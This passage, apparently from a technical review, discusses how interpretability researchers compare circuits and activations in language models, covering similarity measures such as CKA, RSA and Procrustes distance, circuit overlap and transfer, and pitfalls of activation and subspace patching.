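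Suppose that four inputs have the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and that the second set stretches the first coordinate tenfold. The four measures give very different results:

| Measure | What it ignores | Result for the stretched set |
|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | Any invertible linear map | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection and overall scale | 0.71 |
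| RSA (rank correlation of distances) | Rotation, reflection, scale and anything else that keeps the distances in order | 0 |
| Procrustes distance, after scaling both sets to the same size | Rotation, reflection and overall scale | 0.45 (0 is a perfect match, 2 the maximum) |

CCA gives a perfect score because stretching is an invertible linear map. RSA gives 0 because the stretch makes one of the two most distant pairs the closest. Conversely, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that two sets can agree on the order of all distances and still fail a test based on CKA.

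Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure unchanged by every invertible linear map, such as CCA, can't distinguish between representations with at least as many independent features as inputs. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so CCA would be unable to distinguish between representations of the 200 test prompts that Rai and colleagues used for each variant.

CKA ignores rotations, so it can miss important changes when both sets of activations come from the same model. Suppose that ablating everything outside a circuit makes one of its heads output the negative of its usual vector on every prompt. CKA is still 1, because the dot products between the head's outputs on different prompts haven't changed, but the head's direct contribution to the logit difference has changed sign. Cosine similarity, calculated prompt by prompt, would be −1. Later components read fixed directions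 in the residual stream, so rotations can affect them too.

CKA can also be affected by differences that don't change what a network computes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function while their linear CKA tends to 0, because they contain different numbers of copies of the same features. For example, take two uncorrelated features with equal variance. If one network has ten copies of the first and one of the second, and the other has the reverse, their CKA is only 0.20. The networks can still compute the same function, because the next layer can cancel the duplication by giving each copy a smaller weight.

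### The same inputs in the same order

Row i of X and row i of Y must belong to the same input, or to two inputs that the researcher has matched. For example, the single-feature activations (1, −1, 0, 0) have a CKA of 1 with themselves, but a CKA of 0 with the same values reordered as (0, 0, 1, −1).

The requirement for paired rows is easy to meet when comparing a circuit with the full model. Researchers run each prompt twice, once with the model intact and once with everything outside the circuit ablated, and each prompt supplies one row to each matrix. Prompt variants can also supply pairs if researchers put the same names and objects into both templates. A high score may then mean only that both sets of activations encode the names, regardless of how the circuit uses them.

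Prompts from two different tasks have no natural pairing. For example, no particular greater-than prompt corresponds to an IOI prompt about Mary and John, and changing which prompts are paired changes the similarity score.

One solution is to use shared inputs. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), for instance, compares models by their activations for the same cities. Researchers could likewise run the components of two circuits on the same ordinary text. The score would measure how similarly the components represent that text, but this may be a poor guide to what they do on either task.

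Some researchers compare different datasets anyway. *Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity* (2024), a study of models that estimate pulse from video, does this but warns that the mismatch between the datasets may dilute the signal. It also describes an alternative that calculates CKA between a model's layers separately for each dataset, so both layers in each calculation receive the same inputs. But matching patterns of similarity would show only that the layers relate to one another in the same way on both datasets, and the activations could still be quite different.

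### One input can determine the score

Two features with activations (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) on four inputs have a CKA of 0. Adding a fifth input on which both features equal 10 raises the CKA to about 0.95, even though the features are still unrelated on the other four. Both means rise from 0 to 2, and centring gives (−1, −3, −2, −2, 8) and (−2, −2, −1, −3, 8). Their dot product is 80 and each has a squared length of 82, so CKA = 80²/(82 × 82) ≈ 0.95.

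An outlier in only one set has the opposite effect. The activations (1, −1, 1, −1, 0) have a CKA of 1 with an identical copy. Changing the last value in the copy to 10 lowers the CKA to 0.05.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derive a general result. Take a centred set of activations and a copy in which a subset S stays where it is and all the other points move the same distance in the same direction. As that distance grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches:

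ρ/(1 − ρ) × (squared length of S's mean) / (mean squared length of all activations) × √D

Here ρ is the proportion of points in S, which is at most one half, and D is the effective number of dimensions along which the activations vary. Since CKA uses centred activations, moving all the points but one is the same as moving that one point the other way. With 10,000 inputs, ρ/(1 − ρ) is about 0.0001 in both cases, so the limit is usually very small.

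One test of CKA used activations for 10,000 images from the last hidden layer of an image classifier. Moving some of the activations reduced CKA between the original and modified sets almost to 0, even though the direction of the move didn't affect how a linear classifier separated the classes, and the same classifier was still over 90% accurate on both sets. Moving a single image's activation also reduced CKA drastically, but it had to move a long way.

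Davari and colleagues also retrained a network to change the CKA between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. Its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they maximised the similarity between all layers, and to 85.4% when they minimised it. They also made a plot of the similarities between layers look like a Christmas tree. The training objective didn't specify how to change the scores, but in the network with maximised similarity, the last layer's activations for part of one image class had moved away from all the others, much as in the theorem.

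Davari and colleagues say that some of these deliberate manipulations may not arise in many applications, but they also cite earlier work in which naturally occurring outliers, a few dominant images, explained the high CKA between the late layers of large networks. In language models, the massive activations that Sun and colleagues found at the first token could have the same effect if a researcher includes that position in the comparison.

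### Too few prompts

CKA also rises when there are few inputs and many features, even if the two sets are unrelated. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for random matrices. If both have P features and N inputs, it simplifies to:

expected CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

With 768 features, two random matrices would score about 0.79 on 200 inputs, 0.43 on 1,000 and 0.07 on 10,000. Real activations tend to vary along fewer directions, so the inflation should be smaller, but unrelated activations could still get a substantial score on 200 or even 1,000 prompts.

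Most of the bias comes from each input's dot product with itself, which is always positive. Debiased CKA leaves these terms out of its estimate and can range from −1 to 1. Murphy and colleagues found that it stayed near 0 for random matrices of any width, while standard CKA rose towards 1 as they added features.

They then compared image-recognition networks with recordings of brain activity from people viewing the same images. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the images barely changed standard CKA, and made no difference for magnetic recordings (MEG). Debiased CKA was 0 for the shuffled data and slightly positive for correctly ordered brain scans (fMRI), but showed no similarity for MEG. This shuffled control would also be useful in circuit studies, because it shows how much of a score doesn't depend on matching individual prompts.

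Debiasing helps only partly with outliers. In the example with five inputs, it lowers the score from 0.95 to about 0.001, because a lone outlier contributes mainly through its dot product with itself. If a sixth input also has the value 10 in both sets, the debiased score rises to 0.97.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) re-examined the claim that different networks' representations are converging. They found that increasing a network's width or depth can inflate similarity scores, and they used random permutations to calibrate the scores. After calibration, the convergence found by global measures such as CKA largely disappeared, but networks still tended to agree on which inputs were nearest neighbours.

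The number of inputs needed also depends on the version of CKA. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models was stable with 10,000 images, but that a version that gives more weight to small distances needed 30,000.

### Whether the measures track function

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tested whether similarity measures respond to changes that affect what a network can do, but not to other changes. It used BERT language models, and the measures it tested included PWCCA, a weighted version of CCA.

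The first test compared BERT models that differed only in the random seed used for training. Measured by PWCCA, layer 7 in one model was less similar to layer 7 in another than to any other layer in its own model. CKA and Procrustes distance were better at matching corresponding layers.

Of the three measures compared here, CKA was the least sensitive to deleted information. Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one at a time, starting with the smallest, and trained a classifier to detect sentiment from what was left. They counted the change as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between models trained with different random seeds. With CKA, the change became detectable only after 97% of the components had been deleted and the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). With Procrustes distance, it became detectable at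 about 85% of components, when accuracy was 70%, and with PWCCA at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%.

CKA misses these losses because it gives most weight to the directions with the largest variation. Suppose the standard deviation of the activations is ten times as large along one direction as along another, and only the direction with less variation affects the answer. Deleting that direction lowers CKA from 1 to 0.99995.

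For a broader test, Ding and colleagues took the most accurate representation in each collection as a reference. They measured the distance from it to every other representation and correlated those distances with the differences in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for the language models. A higher correlation means that the measure tracks function better.

| What varies | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
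|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

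The last three rows are the most relevant to generalisation, because the activations came from familiar kinds of sentences and the accuracies from unfamiliar ones. All three measures had some success with misleading word overlap, but almost none with numbers. Similar activations on familiar prompts are therefore weak evidence that two models will behave alike on new ones. Procrustes distance was the most consistent of the three measures across the language tests, but it also failed on the hardest of them.

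Researchers disagree about what counts as similar, so no measure can be best at everything. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compares 24 measures using six tests, each based on a different definition of similarity. Two of the tests check whether similarity tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Others check whether a measure can distinguish models trained on correct labels from models trained on random ones, or distinguish models that relied on different shortcuts in the training data.

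*Measuring the Measures* (2025) instead tested how well measures separate families of models. RSA did best, with a separation score of 3.95, followed by a measure that matches individual neurons, at 3.59. Procrustes distance scored 3.03, and a measure that allows any linear map scored 2.02. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) also found that separation got worse as measures allowed more flexible mappings. These results are a good reason to use RSA to identify a model's family, but two models from different families could still perform a task in the same way.

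The choice of measure may matter most in close comparisons. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) found that RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance ranked 27 representations similarly overall, but much of that agreement came from the large gap between trained models and controls. Without the controls, the rankings of the remaining 16 representations agreed much less, and CKA reordered the trained models the most. Comparing a circuit with its model, or two variants of a task, is more like comparing trained models with each other than comparing them with controls.

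### Simplified activations that fail on new inputs

A CKA score measures similarity only on the inputs used to calculate it. *Contravariance Theory* points out that a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the representations match on other inputs, unless the original inputs are varied enough to determine how the representations behave everywhere.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, showed a similar problem by running a model with simplified activations. They measured how much a head's attention changed and how often the original and simplified models made the same prediction, but did not use CKA.

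Their first models were two-layer transformers trained to close brackets correctly, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They simplified the second layer's keys and queries, the vectors whose dot products determine where a head attends. They used 1,000 training sequences to find the directions that best captured these vectors, then discarded the rest. With only four directions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers.

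Even with eight directions, the simplified model failed on some sequences with 11 or 12 levels of nesting that the original handled correctly. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the strongest directions capture coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and miss finer distinctions that the model needs on new inputs. CKA could easily miss the same distinctions, because it also gives little weight to weak directions.

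An explanation based on a simplified model can also overestimate how well the original model generalises. When the head was forced to attend only to its top-scoring token, the simplified model matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate.

The problem also appeared in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Models with simplified heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The gap was largest for names that had already appeared in the code. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on these names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. This head behaved like an induction head, one of the kinds of head in the IOI circuit.

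All these models were small, and each experiment simplified only one head or layer. Finding the main directions from a wider range of inputs might narrow the gaps, but the simplification could still remove weak features that matter for new inputs.

### CKA and patching in GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, used CKA and activation patching on GPT-2 small and DistilGPT-2. DistilGPT-2 is a six-layer version of the 12-layer GPT-2 small. Its developers initialised it from every other layer of GPT-2 small and trained it to imitate that model's outputs.

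They calculated debiased linear CKA on 1,000 short stories, averaging each layer's activations over all the tokens in a story. The result depended considerably on which layers they compared. CKA averaged 0.921 between layers at the same relative depth, falling from 0.9998 in the earliest layers to 0.790 in the latest. It averaged only 0.752 between layers with the same number, and was 0.314 for layer 5.

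DistilGPT-2 may not have kept most of GPT-2's circuits, despite the average similarity of 0.921. On IOI, its accuracy was 35.2%, compared with 94.8% for GPT-2, and its mean logit difference was −0.47 instead of 2.94, so it usually preferred the wrong name. On greater-than, however, its accuracy was 87.3%, not far below GPT-2's 94.0%.

Patching also gave different results for the two tasks. For greater-than, Faumi and Sumanathilaka patched heads 0.1 and 1.5, which encode the starting year. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, the effects were 0.52 and 0.47 in DistilGPT-2, compared with 0.61 and 0.56 in GPT-2. For IOI, patching the seven circuit heads in DistilGPT-2's six layers had very little effect. Those seven include head 0.1, so the same head had a large effect on greater-than and almost none on IOI.

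The high CKA and the failure on IOI don't directly contradict each other, because Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured CKA on stories but did the patching on task prompts. Averaging over a whole story also hides what happens at the last token, where the model has to predict the name. A fairer test would calculate CKA at the final position of the IOI and greater-than prompts, to see whether it was lower for IOI, the task that DistilGPT-2 can't do. Both models can process the same prompts, so the inputs would already be paired.

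Faumi and Sumanathilaka also looked for heads in DistilGPT-2 that had taken over the function of GPT-2's name movers. The closest matches had CKA scores between 0.18 and 0.52, and none attended selectively to the correct name. The match for head 11.2 had the lowest CKA, although its attention pattern correlated with the original's at 0.78. On the greater-than task, DistilGPT-2's head 4.1 seemed to replace GPT-2's head 9.1, with an average correlation of 0.945 between their attention patterns. They acknowledge that they haven't verified the whole greater-than circuit in DistilGPT-2, so this match doesn't establish that the two models use the same mechanism.

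They propose that a circuit survives if its essential steps fit into the smaller model's layers. But both circuits in GPT-2 depend on heads in layers 9 to 11, which DistilGPT-2 doesn't have, so depth alone can't explain why DistilGPT-2 lost one circuit and rebuilt at least part of the other. Two circuits in one pair of models are also too few to test the idea.

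## When structure, output and activations disagree

Measures of structure, output and activations often disagree, and the pattern of disagreement can help researchers choose between explanations. DistilGPT-2's activations closely matched GPT-2's, yet the smaller model failed on IOI. In Rai and colleagues' pairs of variants, edge overlap was nearly the same whether one or both circuits transferred.

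### What each pattern supports

The table gives the most natural interpretation of each combination of scores for two circuits found under different conditions. "High" transfer means each circuit works on the other's prompts.

| Overlap | Transfer | Activation similarity | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The model uses one mechanism |
| High | High | Low | The same parts do the same job, but with different content or signals |
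| High | Low | High | Each circuit lacks a few parts that the other condition needs |
| High | Low | Low | The shared parts do different work |
| Low | High | High | The searches picked different parts of one mechanism |
| Low | High | Low | Either of two routes can produce the answer |
| Low | Low | High | Different parts compute similar information, or the similarity has nothing to do with the task |
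| Low | Low | Low | The model uses separate mechanisms |

Each pattern of scores can be explained in more than one way. High scores on all three measures can also come from circuits made mostly of MLP blocks that every task needs, which is why Li and Subramani measured the specificity gap. If the circuit search failed under one condition, all three scores can be low, as probably happened with Qwen's three-box circuit.

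### One copying task, 75 circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits change when the rule stays the same and only the frequency of the words in the prompt changes. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model must continue with the target.

Each of the four frequency bands contained 703 lowercase, single-token words, grouped by how often they occur in the Pythia models' training data. All four bands had the same distribution of word lengths. A control condition mixed the bands, drawing each word in proportion to its frequency.

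The experiment used ACDC, a search that removes edges one at a time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Five conditions, with three fresh samples of prompts each, gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in all. The four larger models gave the right word at least 92.9% of the time in every band. Pythia-70m did so only 30% to 67% of the time, so its results are harder to interpret. Every circuit outperformed 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and removing any circuit reduced accuracy to almost 0.

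The table gives the Jaccard index for edges, the accuracy of circuits from the two lower bands on prompts from the two higher bands and vice versa, and a measure called transfer efficiency.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Low-band circuits on high bands | High-band circuits on low bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.80 | 0.76 | 43.1% | 29.3% | 81% |
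| Pythia-160m | 0.59 | 0.56 | 91.8% | 86.1% | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96.5% | 91.7% | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.48 | 0.47 | 92.5% | 83.4% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 | 92.1% | 71.7% | 97% |

In Pythia-1.4b, searches on different bands overlapped by 0.37, and two searches on the same band overlapped by only 0.39. Most of the difference between bands therefore comes from the instability of the search, so the low overlap is not good evidence of separate mechanisms. The band itself accounts for a gap of 0.013 to 0.032, which is small but statistically reliable in all five models. Detecting this requires more than one search per band.

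Circuits from the lower bands transferred better to high-frequency words than high-frequency circuits did to the lower bands, by 4.7 to 20.4 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words keep more edges and tend to contain the other circuits' edges. The explanation is plausible, but a circuit that scores 71.7% where the model scores over 92% is not a full substitute. In Pythia-1.4b, the mechanism may be the same across bands even though the individual circuits aren't interchangeable.

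### Transfer efficiency

The edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions form what Bayat Makou and colleagues call the universal core. To find out whether a circuit's other edges serve only its own band, they add those edges to the core and measure how much accuracy improves:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other four conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

Transfer efficiency is 1 if the added edges help every condition equally and near 0 if they help only their own. In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others, giving a transfer efficiency of 0.97. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only about 0.01.

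The paper defines the added edges as those found in only one condition, but its results don't fit that definition. In every model, the gain equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, yet a separate breakdown shows that edges found in only one condition contribute almost none of that gap. The test therefore seems to have added all of a circuit's edges outside the core, including many that several conditions share. If so, the 81–97% is good evidence that whole circuits transfer, but little evidence about edges unique to one band.

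In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recover 99% or more of the gap between the core and the full circuit. Only 1–2% of the edges found in a single condition appeared in all three samples from that condition, compared with 57–82% of core edges. The core also contains the heads expected for copying. In Pythia-1.4b, it includes all 25 heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the word to be copied.

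A small accuracy advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 remained for a circuit's own band. It disappeared under zero ablation, which Bayat Makou and colleagues take as a sign that resample ablation had created it. That inference is weak because, under zero ablation, the added edges raised accuracy by at most 0.004 in the three largest models and lowered it in Pythia-70m, so only Pythia-160m offers a useful comparison. The full circuits worked better under mean ablation, but transfer efficiency in Pythia-1.4b fell to 66%. The advantage for the circuit's own band was not statistically significant there, though with so few circuits the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

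The results also depend heavily on keeping only the selected edges intact. When Bayat Makou and colleagues switched to source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, the universal core's accuracy rose by 0.22 in Pythia-70m and by 0.85 in Pythia-1.4b (from about 0.12 to about 0.97). Source-level evaluation alone would have made the core look nearly complete, even though its own edges recover only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy.

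### Swapping activations between bands

Bayat Makou and colleagues first compared activations by using CKA on the residual streams of each circuit and the full model, run on the same prompts. The median CKA was at least 0.93, and at least 0.98 in models of up to a billion parameters. These scores measure how well a circuit reproduces its model's activations. They don't show whether two bands have similar activations, because CKA needs paired prompts and prompts from different bands have no natural pairing. The scores also need a baseline, because on 225 prompts, the size of each test set, two unrelated random matrices with Pythia-1.4b's 2,048 features would have a standard CKA of about 0.90.

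Interchange interventions compare the bands directly and provide a causal check that cosine similarity and CKA do not. For example, if the target is "river" in one prompt and "engine" in another, the researcher runs the model on the "engine" prompt but replaces the residual stream at the last position with its value from the "river" prompt. If the model now answers "river", later layers can use the replacement activation as they would the original.

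Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that succeed. In the four models with more than 70 million parameters, it was at least 0.94 for every pair of bands at the layer where swaps worked best. Accuracy for swaps between bands was within 0.004 of accuracy for swaps within a band. In Pythia-70m, accuracy was 0.47 for both kinds of swap.

This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it appears. The best layer was the last in three models and close to the last in the other two. By that point, the residual stream at the end of the prompt already contains the answer, and the model converts it into logits in the same way for every word. Even completely different mechanisms would pass the test if they had written their answers there. Swapping activations in the layers that find and copy the target, or swapping single heads' outputs, would be more informative.

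The bands do differ in how late the model's prediction settles. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the residual stream at each earlier layer. The prediction settled 78–90% of the way through the model for rare words and 61–72% for common words. The delay was larger in Pythia-1.4b than in Pythia-70m, and its cause is unknown. The extracted circuits had nearly the same delay as the full models. A circuit can therefore transfer well between two sets of prompts even if the model processes them differently.

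### Whether the tests could have found a difference

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the same tests can detect a difference when one exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two known mechanisms. A cue at the start of each prompt indicates whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a table it memorised in training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can have different answers.

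Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small four-layer transformers, seven of which learned both rules. In six of those seven, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. The two rules therefore relied on different components, which the researchers established before searching for any circuits.

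In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, and circuits for different rules 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06. This control shows that the method can separate two mechanisms when one depends on attention and the other on MLP blocks. Differences between frequency bands would probably be much subtler. The control also did not include interchange interventions.

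A replication on subject–verb agreement gave broadly similar results. The models had to choose "is" or "are" despite a nearer noun of the opposite number, and the nouns came from three frequency bands. Transfer efficiency was 0.94 to 0.99, and circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band. Pythia-410m was the only model whose circuits were significantly more accurate on their own band, by 0.019. The circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger, and the transfer asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, which supports the explanation based on circuit size. The replication didn't include CKA, interchange interventions or source-level evaluation.

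The design would have missed several kinds of specialisation. For the copying task, an own-band advantage had to be at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, for the design to have an 80% chance of detecting it. ACDC kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions without any effect on transfer. The tests also couldn't detect different features inside the same component. The results show that low overlap can occur without separate mechanisms. However, they all come from one family of models and the task fixes the rule in advance, so they don't show that the failed transfers in Rai and colleagues' study had the same cause.

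Overlap can correlate with other measures across models but not within them. When Bayat Makou and colleagues pooled all five models, the share of a circuit's edges in the universal core had a correlation of 0.96 with the circuit's size, but the average correlation within single models was 0.01. The pooled correlation came from differences between models in both measures. Pooled correlations also disappeared or reversed within models for 47 of 80 pairs of structural and functional measures, and for 66 of 80 pairs of structural and activation measures.

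Hanna and colleagues found high correlations between overlap and transfer within a single model, so pooling across models can't explain them. Their circuits ranged from complete failure to complete success on one another's tasks. By contrast, nearly all the circuits for different frequency bands transferred well, which left little variation in transfer for overlap to predict.

### Many circuits for one task

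Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tried to find circuits for the same task that were as different as possible. They searched for subgraphs they call sheaves, which can perform a task when all the other edges carry zeros. Their method learns which edges to keep by gradient descent. After finding one sheaf, they penalised reuse of its edges and searched again.

On IOI in GPT-2, this produced sheaves of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 of the model's 32,491 edges, about twice the 46 expected for two random sets of these sizes. Their Jaccard index was 0.041. On the other benchmark tasks, the index for two accurate sheaves was between 0.05 and 0.11. Across 20 searches on IOI, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one sheaf, but only 11 appeared in all of them. Even without the penalty, the sheaves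 from 20 searches with different random starting points shared only 20 edges.

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this. A model has so many possible subsets of edges that, if edges contribute roughly additively to the answer, some very different subsets will have almost the same total contribution. When the right answer leads by a clear margin, small differences between these totals don't change the prediction.

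They conclude that GPT-2 has several mechanisms for IOI that are all active in normal operation, unlike the backup heads that take over after an ablation. They have strong evidence that several subgraphs are sufficient, but much weaker evidence that the intact model relies on each of them. Setting everything outside a subgraph to zero puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal operation, and a search that rewards only right answers can select subgraphs that depend on that state.

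The smallest sheaf found has three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. It chooses the right name on 86.7% of prompts. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, so it lowers the logits of the names it attends to. The sheaf keeps the edge that supplies the content the head copies, but none of the edges that determine where it attends. The head presumably attends equally to every position and suppresses each name in proportion to how often it occurs. If "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, it would suppress "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit.

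If this is right, the sheaf solves IOI without duplicate token heads, S-inhibition heads or ordinary name movers. It would then probably rank "John" above "Mary" on Nainani and colleagues' prompts that mention Mary three times, whereas GPT-2 small still ranks "Mary" higher. So perfect or near-perfect accuracy on one template is poor evidence that a subgraph will behave like the model on another.

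The number of alternative circuits also depends on how much the circuit has to reproduce. Chen and colleagues repeated the IOI searches with Edge Pruning. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 0.06 when the search rewarded only the right answer, but 0.34 when it rewarded matching the model's whole output distribution. With ACDC, they varied the order in which the search went through the heads in a layer. Under resample ablation, 174 of the 608 edges found in any run appeared in every run. Under zero ablation, 302 of 6,951 did.

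Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why circuits for one task may differ: an unstable search, several minimal subgraphs that capture the same computation, and independent pathways in the model itself. They claim direct support only for the first two. They say that establishing the third would require targeted ablations of several circuits.

### One head, different signals

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes the opposite case, in which the same component appears in both circuits but receives different signals. Its method traces a circuit for each prompt without patching. For each attention head, it looks for the smallest set of signals from earlier components whose removal would stop the head attending to a given token. Two circuits count as similar only if they share signals as well as components.

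On IOI, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clear groups depending on whether the recipient or the giver comes first, while Pythia-160m's circuits grouped by finer details of wording.

Name mover head 9.9 receives opposing signals in GPT-2's two groups, and the researchers had a language model describe them. According to its descriptions, when the giver comes first, four heads mark the recipient's name as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 uses that mark. When the recipient comes first, the mark would identify the wrong person, and head 9.9 relies on more general cues about repeated or parallel structure. The researchers call these descriptions suggestive, and only 63% of GPT-2's signals had a description that fitted their strongest examples better than random text.

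The study that found the difference in signals did not test whether its circuits transfer between name orders. In the same model, however, Rai and colleagues' recipient-first circuit did much worse on giver-first prompts than their giver-first circuit did. The difference in signals therefore coincides with a difference in function, although the two studies defined and found their circuits differently. To test whether the two differences are connected, researchers could insert the signals from one name order into head 9.9 on prompts with the other.

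The same method was applied to mGPT, a multilingual model. Its IOI circuits in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese shared many components, but they grouped first by name order and then, within each order, by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and family distance was 0.88, based on only six language pairs.

### Text and image versions of a task

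Two circuits can also agree at one stage and differ at another, which a single overall verdict can hide. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) studied three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters that accept both text and images. In one of their five tasks, the model counts the bananas in a list of words or in a picture. For each version of a task, they took the smallest circuit of attention heads and individual neurons with a faithfulness above 0.8.

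Each circuit has three parts, defined by position in the prompt. The data part processes the list or picture, the query part processes the question, and the generation part works at the last token. On an overlap scale where 0 is the overlap between random circuits and 1 means identical circuits, the text and image circuits scored almost 0 in the data part, 0.12 in the query part and 0.38 in the generation part.

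They then exchanged one part at a time, for example by running a text circuit with the query components from the image circuit. This is a transfer test, not an interchange intervention, because it changes which components stay intact without changing the input. Exchanging the query or generation parts had little effect on faithfulness, but exchanging the data parts lowered it as much as substituting random components did.

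The query parts are therefore a second example of low overlap with high transfer. They are a harder test than the frequency bands because their inputs differ much more, and the random substitutes show that not just any components would work. The data parts had both low overlap and low transfer, which suggests separate processing.

Nikankin and colleagues measured activation similarity by matching each piece of an image to the most similar word in the equivalent text and averaging the cosine similarities. The average rose gradually and became high only in late layers, after the model had passed information from the image to later positions. They suspected that this delay makes the models less accurate on images than on text, and tested the idea by copying image activations from late layers back into earlier ones. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a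 third of the gap. They chose the layers that worked best, which may account for some of the improvement. Extra processing alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because the same procedure helped text prompts less in about 79% of cases.

### When a swap creates the effect it measures

Interchange interventions can mislead too, particularly when researchers replace only part of an activation. They often do this to find the direction that encodes one piece of information, such as which name came first. With a and b as a component's activations on two prompts and v as a direction of length 1, patching b along v gives:

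patched activation = b + (v·a − v·b) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a subspace of a component's activation can change the output even when the component plays no part in the difference between the two prompts. Suppose the component's activations on the two prompts are a = (2, 0) and b = (−2, 0). Later components don't read the first coordinate, which differs between the prompts, but they do read the second, which is 0 on both. Replacing the whole of b with a therefore has no effect on the output.

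Now let v point halfway between the two coordinate axes, so v = (1, 1)/√2. The patched activation is (−2, 0) + (2, 2) = (0, 2). The second coordinate, which is 0 on both prompts, rises to 2, and the output changes. The patch has used a difference in the first coordinate, which no later component uses, to activate the second, which is normally dormant. A researcher who saw only the changed output would conclude that v encodes the difference between the prompts.

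MLP blocks are especially vulnerable. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions in neuron space have no effect on anything later. The risk is greatest when researchers use gradient descent to find the direction with the largest effect, as in distributed alignment search (DAS). On the IOI task, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the names' positions, although the layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit.

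Comparing the patch's effect with that of patching the whole component can expose the problem. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching along the misleading direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%. But a larger effect than the whole component's doesn't prove an illusion, because the direction that Makelov and colleagues validated as genuine also had a larger effect. Another check is to remove the part of v that doesn't affect later components, then patch again. In the example, this leaves (0, 1), and patching along it changes nothing because both activations are 0 in that direction.

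In a published reply, Wu and others (2024), a different team from the one that studied variance in circuit discovery, argue that such effects can still be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues themselves discuss another interpretation of the same patch, in which the component contains two directions that both carry the information but normally cancel each other. They find this implausible as a general account, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would need such a pair. A dormant direction has no effect on ordinary prompts, so successful patches along it on two tasks would not show that the model uses the same signal for both.

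The main swaps by Bayat Makou and colleagues avoid this problem because they replace the entire residual stream at one position. The team also used a version of DAS, which found subspaces of 12 to 32 dimensions that distinguished the frequency bands. The DAS interventions succeeded every time in all five models, including Pythia-70m, where swapping the whole residual stream worked only 47% of the time. The two tests may define success differently, but a learned swap that outperforms a complete one needs the further check.

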